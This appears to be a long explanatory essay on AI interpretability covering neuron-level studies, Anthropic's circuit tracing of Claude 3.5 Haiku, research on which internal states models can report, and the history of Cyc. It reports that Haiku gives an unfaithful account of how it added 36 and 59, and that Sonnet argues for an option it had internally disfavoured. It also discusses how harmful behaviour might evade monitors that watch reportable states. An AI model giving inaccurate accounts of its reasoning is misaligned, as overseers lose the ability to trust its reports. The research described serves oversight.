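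The essay also reinterprets the circuit that *Zoom In* used to introduce superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. In 2020, *Zoom In* interpreted this as the network storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the structure this interpretation requires.

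He proposes a different explanation, recursive generalization, for most of the remaining mixtures. As training goes on, a neuron begins to detect things related to what it already detects. One neuron in a language model began with the letters "iy", extended to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its inputs were unrelated. Another neuron fired on "pr", on strings of encoded web addresses and on some Bengali text. When Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found that they were "pr" words too.

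Cammarata's result on InceptionV1's last layer may be his most important for judging what builders must give up to make systems readable. Early researchers could interpret almost no neurons in that layer, which he attributes to ordinary faults in the network's architecture, made worse by weak tools. He retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, using later architectural improvements that other researchers had designed to help deep layers learn. He now rates 99 to 100% of the layer's neurons as easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones used coarser concepts, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, rather than packing unrelated things together. If other researchers confirm this, then in this case builders gave up nothing for readability, because it came from changes they wanted anyway.

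### From 1.7% to 90%

The essay's figure of about 90% comes from Qwen3-32B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It is a share of poles, Cammarata's name for a neuron's positive and negative directions. About 7% more have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI rated only about 5,200 of the 307,200 neurons in an older language model, GPT-2 XL, as interpretable, or 1.7%. Hindustan Times reports that he has since returned to GPT-2 XL and found one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons.

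| Year | Model | What counted as a success | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-2 XL | A description written by an AI model predicts the neuron's activations well | 1.7% |
| 2026 | GPT-2 XL | The neuron has one main meaning | About 70% of 500 |
| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | The pole has one main job | About 90% |

GPT-2 XL has not changed since 2023, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come entirely from better tools and a different standard. Chance alone would rarely shift a result from 500 neurons by more than about 4 percentage points, so the small sample does not explain the rise. In the demanding 2023 test, GPT-4 described each neuron, then used only that description to guess the neuron's activation on each piece of a text. The score measured how well the guesses matched the actual activations. A neuron with an obvious theme could fail because GPT-4 described it clumsily or guessed badly. The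 2026 audits instead assess whether the things that activate a neuron belong together.

That judgement depends on several choices by the auditor, as Cammarata acknowledges. One is whether to count weak activations. His neuron for the *Titanic* fires weakly on stories of other voyages and on steam engines, so an auditor who includes weak activations will find more things that a neuron responds to. Another is whether to count the same idiom in two languages as one thing. In small sets that he studied more closely, he estimates that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures, counting only strong activations. He says he included a single score mainly because early reviewers felt lost without one, and he advises against relying on it. Zvi likewise warns that the jump from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison.

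Tools can also make a neuron seem to have more unrelated functions than it does. This happened with the *Titanic* neuron because one of Cammarata's tools examined only the text before each activation. Often the neuron was firing because the next word was going to be "boat".

### What a neuron does to the output

A name like "V shape" summarises what makes a neuron fire, but not how the neuron affects the model's output. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured such effects in a grammar task in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with about 459,000 neurons, had to continue phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like" with a verb that agrees with "athlete" ("does", not "do").

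The researchers scored each neuron's influence on 300 pairs of examples and kept the most influential ones as the circuit. They then tested the circuit on 40 new pairs by fixing every other neuron at its average activation. Let *m* be the margin by which the model prefers the right verb. Their measure of faithfulness is

(*m*(circuit) − *m*(none)) / (*m*(whole model) − *m*(none)),

where "none" means that all the neurons are at their averages. A value of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the model's full preference. They also ran the reverse test, fixing the circuit and leaving everything else free, which should destroy the preference if the circuit is complete. About 100 neurons were enough to control the behaviour, and about 200 did nearly perfectly on both tests. The attention layers, which carry information from word to word, kept running throughout, so these neurons are not the whole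 mechanism.

Circuits made of neurons turned out to be as small as circuits made of autoencoder features. A layer of neurons computes its activations and then mixes them into an output that later layers use. Autoencoders did better in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons used the mixed output. Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times fewer units when they used the activations instead. They suspect that applying a simple function to each neuron makes the individual activations meaningful, and that mixing destroys this meaning. Using neurons also avoids having to train an autoencoder.

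*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what each neuron adds to the output. The work was done in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, whose 2023 research did much to turn the field away from neurons. One neuron in a Llama model fires both for a question about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs are as odd a mixture as cats and cars, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". An automatic description of when the neuron fires does not mention John.

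They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that its contribution keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though most of those represented concepts related to the fact. These results suggest that a programmer can often say what a neuron contributes even when its triggers look arbitrary. The 2020 hope still fails in its original form, because one neuron can fire in very different situations.

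*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, tests descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents wrote the descriptions. Given a description, a judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a passage would make the neuron fire, but the comparison was with random text, which is easy to rule out. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced it with activations guessed from its description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

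The same researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at every step, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. So the strong activations, which are also the easiest for people to describe, account for most of what neurons do on ordinary text. A rare behaviour may still depend on the weak activations without noticeably changing the average loss on that text.

### Names and combinations

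IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a neuron with one meaning too loosely, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Cammarata replies that little depends on the exact threshold, and that what matters is why things share a neuron. This is a fair answer in the dispute over superposition, because a common origin is evidence that the things weren't grouped arbitrarily. It is less reassuring for a programmer who wants to predict a model's behaviour. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that also responds, in rare cases, to tornadoes, and they accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. A programmer who relied on the label "Colorado" would be right nearly all the time, but would be misled in the unusual cases where an accurate label is most needed.

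Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Cammarata himself presents it as a working hypothesis. Potts made the remark before the November studies, which tested parts of the hypothesis experimentally. The studies do less to address his other complaint, that the essay does not make the underlying problems any easier.

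Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to align AI systems, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. This is consistent with Cammarata's 90%, because knowing what each neuron does doesn't explain how neurons work together, which is Hilton's concern. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which form about 47 billion pairs, before counting larger groups. Nanda shares this concern and suggests that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

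Cammarata expects the combinations to get easier as the map fills in, as in a jigsaw puzzle, because each neuron's neighbours limit what it could be doing. The grammar experiment gives him some support, since only a few hundred neurons mattered for that task and nobody had to examine billions of pairs. But the researchers knew in advance which behaviour they wanted to explain. When Arora and colleagues studied how Llama answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, their method selected 257 neurons. They picked out by hand 23 whose descriptions were particularly meaningful and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, as expected. They say that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

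## How a language model adds 36 and 59

A list of the neurons that matter for a task doesn't explain how they work together to produce an answer. In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers that tried to trace this for individual answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) described the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied it to a range of behaviours. The sum 36 + 59 is a good example of recovering the reason for an answer, because two-digit addition is simple enough for researchers to check what each part of the mechanism responds to.

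### From a prompt to a graph

Circuit tracing starts with a second network, called a transcoder, that imitates the model's neuron layers. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that it takes in a layer's input and is trained to produce the layer's output. Its units are the features. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million of them, and on average about 235 were active at each word or word fragment. Researchers label a feature by reading passages that activate it and checking which words it makes the model more likely to output.

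The transcoder and the model's original attention layers together form a replacement model, which is an imperfect copy of the original. For Haiku, its error in reproducing the neuron layers' outputs was 21.7%. To study one prompt, the researchers add a correction, called an error node, wherever the copy and the original differ. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine which earlier words the model draws information from. The corrected copy then gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt, though it may compute that output through different steps.

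Freezing attention makes the direct effects of features on each other easy to calculate. The effect of feature *s* on a later feature *t* is

*A*(*s* → *t*) = *a*(*s*) × *w*(*s* → *t*),

where *a* is the activation of *s* and *w* is the strength of the connection on this prompt. A feature with an activation of 2 and a connection of 0.5 adds 1 to the input of the later feature. An attribution graph is a map of these effects, from the words of the prompt to the answer.

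Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so an algorithm prunes those with little influence on the answer. Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and leaves the graph explaining 20% less of the behaviour. Researchers then manually group features with similar roles, because single features are often too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during", and no feature was active on all twelve.

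The graph describes the copy, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the researchers reverse the contribution of a group of features in Haiku itself and check whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

### Two routes to 95

There are only 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The researchers ran all of them through the model and plotted which ones activated each feature, so for this task they knew exactly what each feature responds to. They used the plots to correct some of their labels. From text examples alone, they had thought that one feature detects sums ending in 5, but it detects a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

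The graph for 36 + 59 has two main kinds of path. One estimates the size of the sum. Features for a number near 57 feed a feature for "about 36 plus about 60", which feeds a feature for sums near 92. A further path estimates the size more precisely. The other main kind works out the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate the "6 plus 9" feature, which activates features for sums ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95. The size estimate can be several units off and the answer will still be right, because numbers with the same last digit are ten apart.

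The "6 plus 9" feature works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues show why the model needs such an intermediate step. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is high enough. Suppose one feature tried to detect every pair that adds up to 5. Let *u* be the input it gets from the first number and *v* the input from the second. Then

[*u*(1) + *v*(4)] + [*u*(2) + *v*(3)] = [*u*(1) + *v*(3)] + [*u*(2) + *v*(4)].

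If the totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 are both high enough to make the feature fire, the total for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4 must be too, so the feature will also fire for a sum of 4 or 6. Features for particular pairs of digits avoid this problem.

The interventions largely supported the graph. Suppressing the features for a final 6 made Haiku answer 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. Suppressing those for a final 9 gave 91, although the same logic predicts 92, so the researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. The size path stayed mostly intact in both cases, and suppressing the size features did not affect the last-digit path.

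The "6 plus 9" feature is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In one citation of the journal *Polymer*, Haiku has to predict the year in which volume 36 appeared. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995, which again depends on adding a 6 and a 9. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. This is strong evidence for their label, because the prediction changed as the label implies it should, in a setting quite unlike the original sum.

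### The model's own account

The researchers then asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, which is the method taught in school. When the researchers traced the answer 95 in this longer conversation, they found the same features as before.

The answer 98 doesn't rule out carrying, because 9 + 9 also carries a 1. Better evidence is that Haiku's answers spread over a range of about five numbers when the researchers suppressed the "6 plus 9" feature. If the model used the school method, losing the ones column should make every last digit about equally likely. A separate estimate of the sum's size explains the narrow range much better. Ameisen and colleagues also note that Nikankin and colleagues had studied individual neurons and found language models combining similar rough rules.

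Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the way the model learned. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, most of which presumably describe carrying, but it learned to add because training rewarded correct predictions. Nothing in training required its explanation to match its method.

Haiku's explanation is plausible and describes a correct way to add 36 and 59, but it is not faithful, since Haiku didn't add them that way. Checking more sums would not expose the problem, because both methods give the same answers when they work. If the model started answering 85, a programmer who believed its explanation would misunderstand her own program and look for a lost carry, when the fault is more likely to be in the estimate of the sum's size.

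### A quarter of the prompts

The addition example is one of the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A trained reader can usually understand the overall picture in a successful graph within one to two hours, though testing it can take longer. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, each explained prompt requires four to eight hours of reading, in addition to training the transcoder. Anthropic said at the time that understanding the circuits took a few hours of human effort, even on prompts of only tens of words.

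Some of the failures come from error nodes, which have no inputs in the graph and which nobody can interpret. When a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why Haiku refused.

Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graphs can also miss steps that depend on attention. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that the model chose B because a feature had marked B as the correct option, but it did not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. The graphs also show only active features, so they can miss cases where the answer depends on something keeping a feature switched off.

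The interventions also do not confirm everything else in the graphs. The predicted influence of one feature on another correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect of switching off the first. But when the researchers made the same change in the copy and in the original model, the results increasingly diverged over later layers. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that failing to find a dangerous mechanism in a safety audit would be only modest evidence that a model is safe, because the method could easily have missed it.

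### Cheaper graph reading

In May 2025 Anthropic (2025) released its tracing tools for models whose weights anyone can download. Much of the later work is on automating the reading of graphs. *ADAG* (Arora et al., 2026) used ordinary neurons instead of transcoder features and grouped them automatically by their patterns of influence.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave the feature descriptions to the language model GPT-5 mini and asked it to sort them into groups. This cost about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with around 585 features. They tested the method on Google's small model Gemma 2 2B with 100 questions that need a middle step, such as naming the capital of the state containing Dallas. In 97 cases the method found a group for the middle step, which is Texas in this example. Suppressing these groups made the correct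 answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely.

They also annotated 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia text, too many to search by hand, and had another model pick out ten for people to read. Two of those proved interesting. In one, Gemma was completing a sentence about a highway that follows "the North". Features for rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water, apparently because the model was heading towards the completion "North Fork of the Flathead River".

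But the pipeline did poorly on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to capture the known structure. An automatic method like this might miss the mechanism that made the addition example informative. Patel and colleagues found that the pipeline's groups were at least as coherent as those made by people, but language models did the scoring, and a coherent label can still be wrong about what a feature does.

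A preliminary experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026 shows how this happens. Two features both seemed to represent "green". When the model was asked for the colour of grass, suppressing one feature changed its answer to red. Suppressing the other, which turned out to represent the numerical codes for colours, had no effect. The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten sets of similar-looking features and asked it to rank them by how likely each was to change an answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.446 with the usual descriptions and 0.355 when it could also see which later features each one connects to.

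Long texts also remain a problem, since even short transcripts can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, according to Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026). Averaging activations over a whole turn of conversation left far fewer features to read. A judge model preferred the resulting descriptions 77% of the time, but they were less useful for telling one turn from another. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) instead traces only selected words of a model's written reasoning.

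### What a model can report

Haiku's false account of how it adds raises the question of which internal states a model can describe. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues investigated this in newer Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). The title refers to global workspace theory, the theory that information becomes conscious in people when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether the models have experiences.

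Their tool, the Jacobian lens, looks for activations that tend to make the model say a particular word, immediately or later. Let *h* be the activations at one layer. The researchers measured how small changes in *h* affect the activations in the final layer, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix *J*. The model already has a matrix *W* that turns final-layer activations into a score for every word in its vocabulary. Apart from a rescaling step, *WJh* gives each word a score for how strongly *h* disposes the model to say it.

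High-scoring words often appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to say how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" scored highly in the middle layers. Replacing the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time.

These reportable directions are a small part of what the model represents. The researchers split its representations of various concepts into a reportable part and the rest, and found that the reportable part contained only 6 to 7% of the variation. They then asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it. Swapping the reportable part for that of another item put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

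In the clearest experiment, the model used the same information with and without being able to report it. The researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 a passage with lines of roughly equal length and gave it one of three tasks. They then replaced the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties:

| Task | Did numbers score highly in the lens? | Response before the swap | Response after the swap |
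|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | No | Line break in about the right place | Unchanged |
| Give the length of a line | Yes | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | Yes | F | S |

The model had to track line length to break its lines correctly, but it did so without the representation it uses to state the length. That representation appeared only when the model had to answer a question about the length. Results were similar across eleven passages.

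This may partly explain Haiku's false account. The features that added 36 and 59 may have worked automatically, in a form the model could not put into words. The results of arithmetic can be reportable. When Claude Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49. But a model can represent 21 in a reportable form without being able to report how it added 4 and 17.

A model may also fail to report a state that it could report. The researchers began an answer for Sonnet 4.5 by choosing an option the model had previously rejected. The word "BUT" then scored unusually highly in the lens, yet the model argued for that option in 88% of cases.

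The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, and some of its output makes no sense to people. Gurnee and colleagues also can't predict which tasks will use reportable states. They warn that a harmful behaviour might become automatic if training reinforces it enough, and so bypass those states. A programmer who monitored only those states would then miss the behaviour.

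### People misdescribe their thinking too

One might object that this standard is unfair, because people can't see most of their own thinking either. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), draws this comparison, citing the brain processes that control breathing and turn lines on a screen into words. Gurnee and colleagues compare the line-length experiment with blindsight, in which people with damaged vision report seeing nothing but can guess where an object is better than chance. Someone who uses a shortcut to add 36 and 59 in her head might also describe the school method out of habit.

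The comparison is a good reason not to call Haiku's false explanation a lie. To lie, the model would need to have access to its real method and hide it, and nothing in the addition experiment suggests that it did. The comparison also shows that a system can do a task well without being able to explain how, so the false explanation doesn't make the answer 95 any less reliable.

The model's explanation of how it added the numbers is not usable as documentation. When an accountant misremembers how she checked a total, her employer can't inspect her brain and didn't design it. But the builders of a language model chose its structure and training, and they can record every activation and repeat the same computation as often as they like. This gives them better evidence than the model's explanation, even if collecting it is slow and often fails. For some tasks, they can also avoid the problem.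 If a company needs its sums done by carrying, it can have the model pass them to an ordinary calculator program, in which an engineer wrote the carrying step and can point to the line of code.

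## Cyc, a system built from written human concepts

In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat set out to build a general intelligence whose parts people could explain, as an engineer can explain the carrying step they wrote for a calculator. His system, Cyc (from "encyclopedia"), was to run on concepts and rules that people wrote and could read. It is the purest large-scale test of programmer understandability as a constraint, because people wrote or checked nearly every rule in it.

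Lenat wanted to make expert systems, programs that apply rules supplied by specialists, less brittle. A medical program might diagnose measles in a rusty car because nobody had given it a rule that distinguishes cars from patients. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, argued that programs also need a lot of knowledge before they can learn much more, and proposed entering that knowledge by hand. Lenat compared this to priming a pump. He expected that after about a million rules, Cyc could pick up much of the rest by reading.

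### Concepts, rules and a chain of inference

Cyc's smallest units are constants. Each one names a thing, such as France, or a collection, such as all trees. Predicates express properties and relations, such as one thing being located in another. Together these make up Cyc's ontology, the set of concepts in which it represents the world. People combine them into assertions in a formal language, CycL. The rule that people love their children looks roughly like this:

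∀*x* ∀*y* (person(*x*) ∧ parent(*x*, *y*) → loves(*x*, *y*)).

In English, for any *x* and *y*, if *x* is a person and *x* is a parent of *y*, then *x* loves *y*.

The first version of Cyc used a simpler notation that described each concept with a list of attributes. The entry for coke, the fuel, gave its colour as gray and its hardness as high. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) explains that such lists were awkward for "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", which relates three things, and for statements about what one country believes another wants. CycL can express both, as well as statements about other statements.

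Most of Cyc's rules have exceptions, so the system treats them as true by default. It also groups assertions that share the same assumptions into contexts called microtheories. For example, the assertion that you can usually see people's noses holds in an everyday context but not in a context of total darkness.

Programs called inference engines combine assertions to answer questions. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus give the example of asking whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling.

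| Step | Rule | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person's daughter is one of their children | The girl is this person's child |
| 2 | People love their children | The person loves her |
| 3 | People who see an event know who did what | The person knows she took her first step |
| 4 | A first step is a significant accomplishment | The person knows she accomplished something significant |
| 5 | Learning that a loved one has accomplished something significant makes people happy | The person is happy |
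| 6 | People smile when something makes them happy | The person is smiling |

The engine in fact starts by assuming that the person is not smiling and combines statements until it reaches a contradiction, but it needs the same six rules. A programmer who doubts the answer can find the rule she disagrees with and change it. This chain is faithful because its steps produced the answer, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 did not match what it had done.

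A faithful chain can still end in a false conclusion. If each rule holds 99% of the time, independently of the others, all six steps hold about 94% of the time, but all the steps in a hundred-step chain hold only about 37% of the time. Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc often produces arguments that long and acknowledge that long chains of usually true steps can lead to errors.

### Forty years of writing rules

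The ontologists who wrote Cyc's rules looked for knowledge that writers leave out. When readers see a sentence about someone leading a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet", they know the head is the horse's. If "roof" replaces "head", they know the roof is the barn's. An ontologist would record that horses have heads and barns have roofs, and then generalise the first rule to "animals have heads".

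A good generalisation could save the ontologists from writing millions of separate statements. For example, 10,000 kinds of living things form about 50 million pairs. Instead of listing every pair that shares no members, the ontologists wrote one rule: two biological groups don't overlap unless one is part of the other.

Lenat and colleagues had estimated in 1985 that encoding the 30,000 articles of a desk encyclopedia, at about a paragraph a day, would take 150 person-years. They expected to finish, or come close, in roughly a decade. The work grew far beyond that:

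| Year | Assertions | Effort so far | Cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | About 1 million | 100 person-years | Unknown |
| 2001–02 | About 1.5 million | 600 person-years | $60 million |
| 2023 | Tens of millions | 2,000 person-years | About $200 million |

The $200 million figure comes from a history by Yuxi Liu, excerpted in mjtsai's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), which puts the number of assertions at about 30 million. That is roughly $7 per assertion.

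These figures are hard to reconcile. Going from 100 to 600 person-years in seven years would take about 70 full-time staff, but Lenat and Marcus describe Cyc as a 50-person project. The 1995 figure may leave out part of the work. The writer David Auerbach, quoted in Afflictor's *Unfortunately, Not All Facts Are So Clear-Cut*, reports only 5 million assertions after more than 25 years, while another count puts the total at 24.5 million by 2017. The counts probably include different things. Lenat considered the exact number a "red herring" because one general rule can replace millions of specific ones.

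### What Lenat predicted and what Cyc did

In 1995 Lenat wrote that he and Mary Shepherd had begun Cyc "knowing we had little chance of success", but that it was now approaching the point where it could support learning from text, and that his hopes for the next ten years were very high. In 2001 he forecast that Cyc would have 100 million assertions by 2007, about as many things as a typical person knows. By 2023, the year he died, it had less than a third that many and had not become the self-educating system he had promised.

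Cyc's customers included the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic, according to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*. A consortium of American technology companies paid for the first decade of work. After 1994, according to an earlier Stanford Magazine report, Lenat's company Cycorp relied on contracts with government and business.

One application of Cyc looked for insider trading. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a possible case that Cyc found from an old organizational chart. Two people had once sat next to each other, and Cyc had a rule that people who sit next to each other know each other. An investigator can judge how much suspicion this connection deserves.

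Most outside verdicts have been harsh. *One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016) reports that the computer scientist Pedro Domingos called Cyc "the most notorious failure in the history of AI". Marcus, who admired Lenat, was kinder, writing in a tribute quoted in PlanetKR's *Douglas B. Lenat* that Lenat "never completely succeeded" but had shown at least part of the way. Cyc failed to reach Lenat's own goal of general intelligence. Customers evidently found it useful for particular jobs, but that doesn't show that those jobs needed millions of common-sense rules.

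### Thirty million readable rules

A trained person can look up the meaning of each of Cyc's rules, which makes Cyc decomposable in Lipton's terms. It is not simulatable, because nobody can hold all the rules in mind. At ten seconds each, reading 30 million assertions would take about 42 years of full-time work. Working out their consequences would take far longer. Lenat and Marcus estimate that a single step of reasoning could generate tens of billions of new conclusions.

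Early on, Cyc concluded that a bronze statue melted into slag was still a statue. Its programmers had entered a rule that bronze remains bronze when it melts, but no rule about what happens to a statue when it loses its shape. They hadn't foreseen the mistake, but because the rules were readable, they could trace it to the missing rule and repair it once they saw it.

Contradictions are a particular danger in a large body of rules. In ordinary logic, a single contradiction makes every statement provable. If Bob is alive, then Bob is alive or the moon is made of cheese. If Bob is also not alive, the moon must be made of cheese.

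Cyc limits this danger by requiring consistency only within each microtheory, or context. It can list several Jedi in the *Star Wars* context and none in the real world. When an ontologist enters a rule that seems to conflict with an existing one, a software tool alerts her, and she can put the two rules in separate contexts, such as different years.

Default rules can still disagree within a context. In Lenat and Marcus's example, Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria, where most residents speak Basque at home, although most Spaniards speak Spanish. Cyc collects both arguments and prefers the more specific one, so it answers "Basque". A programmer can read both arguments and the reason for the preference. Predicting the answer is harder, because she would have to know every relevant rule, exception and context. Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts in 2023, and in an earlier research edition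 even a trained ontologist could need several minutes to choose the right one for a new rule.

### The 1,100 modules

The need for speed did more damage to readability. A general theorem prover can work with any assertion in CycL, but it is extremely slow. Lenat's team therefore wrote specialised inference modules, 20 by 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. Many keep their own copy of some knowledge in their own notation. Around 2013 the team turned off the general prover after noticing that more than a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out.

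To determine whether Austin is in the Milky Way, the general prover might have to follow dozens of links, from city to state to country and so on. A specialised module stores every such result in advance and looks up the answer in one step. A programmer can still check the answer by following the links herself, but she has to trust that the stored results match the written assertions. She also has to understand the algorithm that another module uses to balance chemical equations. With these modules, the rules in CycL no longer describe everything the system does to reach an answer.

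Time limits also make Cyc harder to predict. It interrupts modules that run too long, so it may miss an answer that follows from its rules. In 1995, Lenat wrote that his team had given up the guarantee of finding every valid conclusion in exchange for speed and a more expressive language. Cycorp also kept the inference engine's code and the full list of modules secret, which made Cyc even harder for outsiders to predict.

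Cyc's readable chains of reasoning helped the team write the modules. When Cyc was too slow at a task, the programmers showed its reasoning to experts who could do the task quickly and asked how they avoided so many steps. The experts' shortcuts often became new modules. This would have been much harder if the experts couldn't follow the system's reasoning.

### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Rich Sutton suggests why projects like Cyc fall behind. Researchers build their own knowledge into AI systems because this helps at first, but the gains level off. Meanwhile, computation keeps getting cheaper, and general methods that can use it, mainly search and learning, overtake the hand-built systems.

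If the price of computation halves every two years, a dollar buys about a million times as much computation after forty years, roughly the length of the Cyc project. The number of hand-written rules grows only with the time people spend writing them. Cycorp couldn't reliably speed up this work by hiring, since its experiments with larger teams generally reduced total output.

Sutton's evidence comes from the history of AI. In chess, programs that relied on massive search beat programs built on human understanding of the game, and programs that combined search with learning later did the same in Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced features that researchers had designed by hand.

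Sutton also argues that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so researchers should build in methods of discovery rather than what people have already discovered. He doesn't mention Cyc, but its ontology is a very large example of what he warns against. Auerbach illustrates the complexity with the rule "cats have four legs", which has exceptions because some cats have lost a leg and a mutant might have five. Writing the rules and their exceptions became a growing burden.

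Language models have since strengthened Sutton's case. In 1995 Lenat used pairs of sentences to show why a machine needs common sense. If the police arrest demonstrators "because they feared violence", "they" means the police, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. He held that statistics could not settle such questions, but models trained to predict text now do so routinely, without hand-written rules about police or demonstrators.

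The lesson is about performance, however, and using more computation doesn't always make a system less readable. Deep Blue relied on massive search, but its programmers wrote the search procedure themselves. Opacity comes with learning, so a builder who wants readable parts can still use cheap computation for search, but gives up much of what learning can find.

### What Cyc's failure leaves open

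Cyc's design was unusual among symbolic systems, which manipulate explicit concepts and rules. Lenat insisted on a language nearly as expressive as English, which made general inference far too slow. Most other symbolic systems accept a less expressive language in return for speed, so Cyc's failure doesn't prove that they must fail too, especially in a narrow field. But any hand-written system with Cyc's ambitions would face the same exceptions and labour costs, so the difference in design is a weak argument for trying again on that scale.

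A better defence is that written rules suit some kinds of knowledge and not others. In *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, Yang (2026) argues that neural networks are good at judging whether two words are near-synonyms, which is a matter of degree, while rules are good at checking formal syntax, where any small departure is wrong. Lenat and Marcus accept that even English may be unable to express what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener. A hand-written ontology also leaves out concepts that people have never named, such as some of those in the chess program AlphaZero. These limits are not a reason to avoid writing down the rules of arithmetic or a company's refund policy.

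### Joining rules to language models

Lenat and Marcus concluded that trustworthy AI would need both a system like Cyc and a language model. They proposed that the Cyc-like system check the language model's statements and generate billions of common-sense sentences to train it. The language model could translate ordinary text into CycL, which would save the ontologists much of their work.

Lenat and Marcus tried the translation step with GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, on one question: whether "you" had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. The result looked nearly right at first, but it had the date touching the object, used the wrong names for several predicates, and included nothing to represent "you". They still thought it might be easier for Cyc to correct such a draft than to translate the sentence from scratch. One question put to an old model is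 little evidence either way about what current models could do.

Another proposed use of Cyc was to supply the reasons that language models could not reliably give. A project with the Cleveland Clinic had already used Cyc in a similar way, to explain statistical correlations between patients' genetic mutations and their diseases. Many of the correlations were accidental, so Cyc looked for a chain of causes that could account for each one. In one example, a mutation affected a protein, which through further steps interfered with bone metabolism and led to early osteoporosis. The chain also implied that the patient would have slightly raised levels of active vitamin D, which researchers could check in the database.

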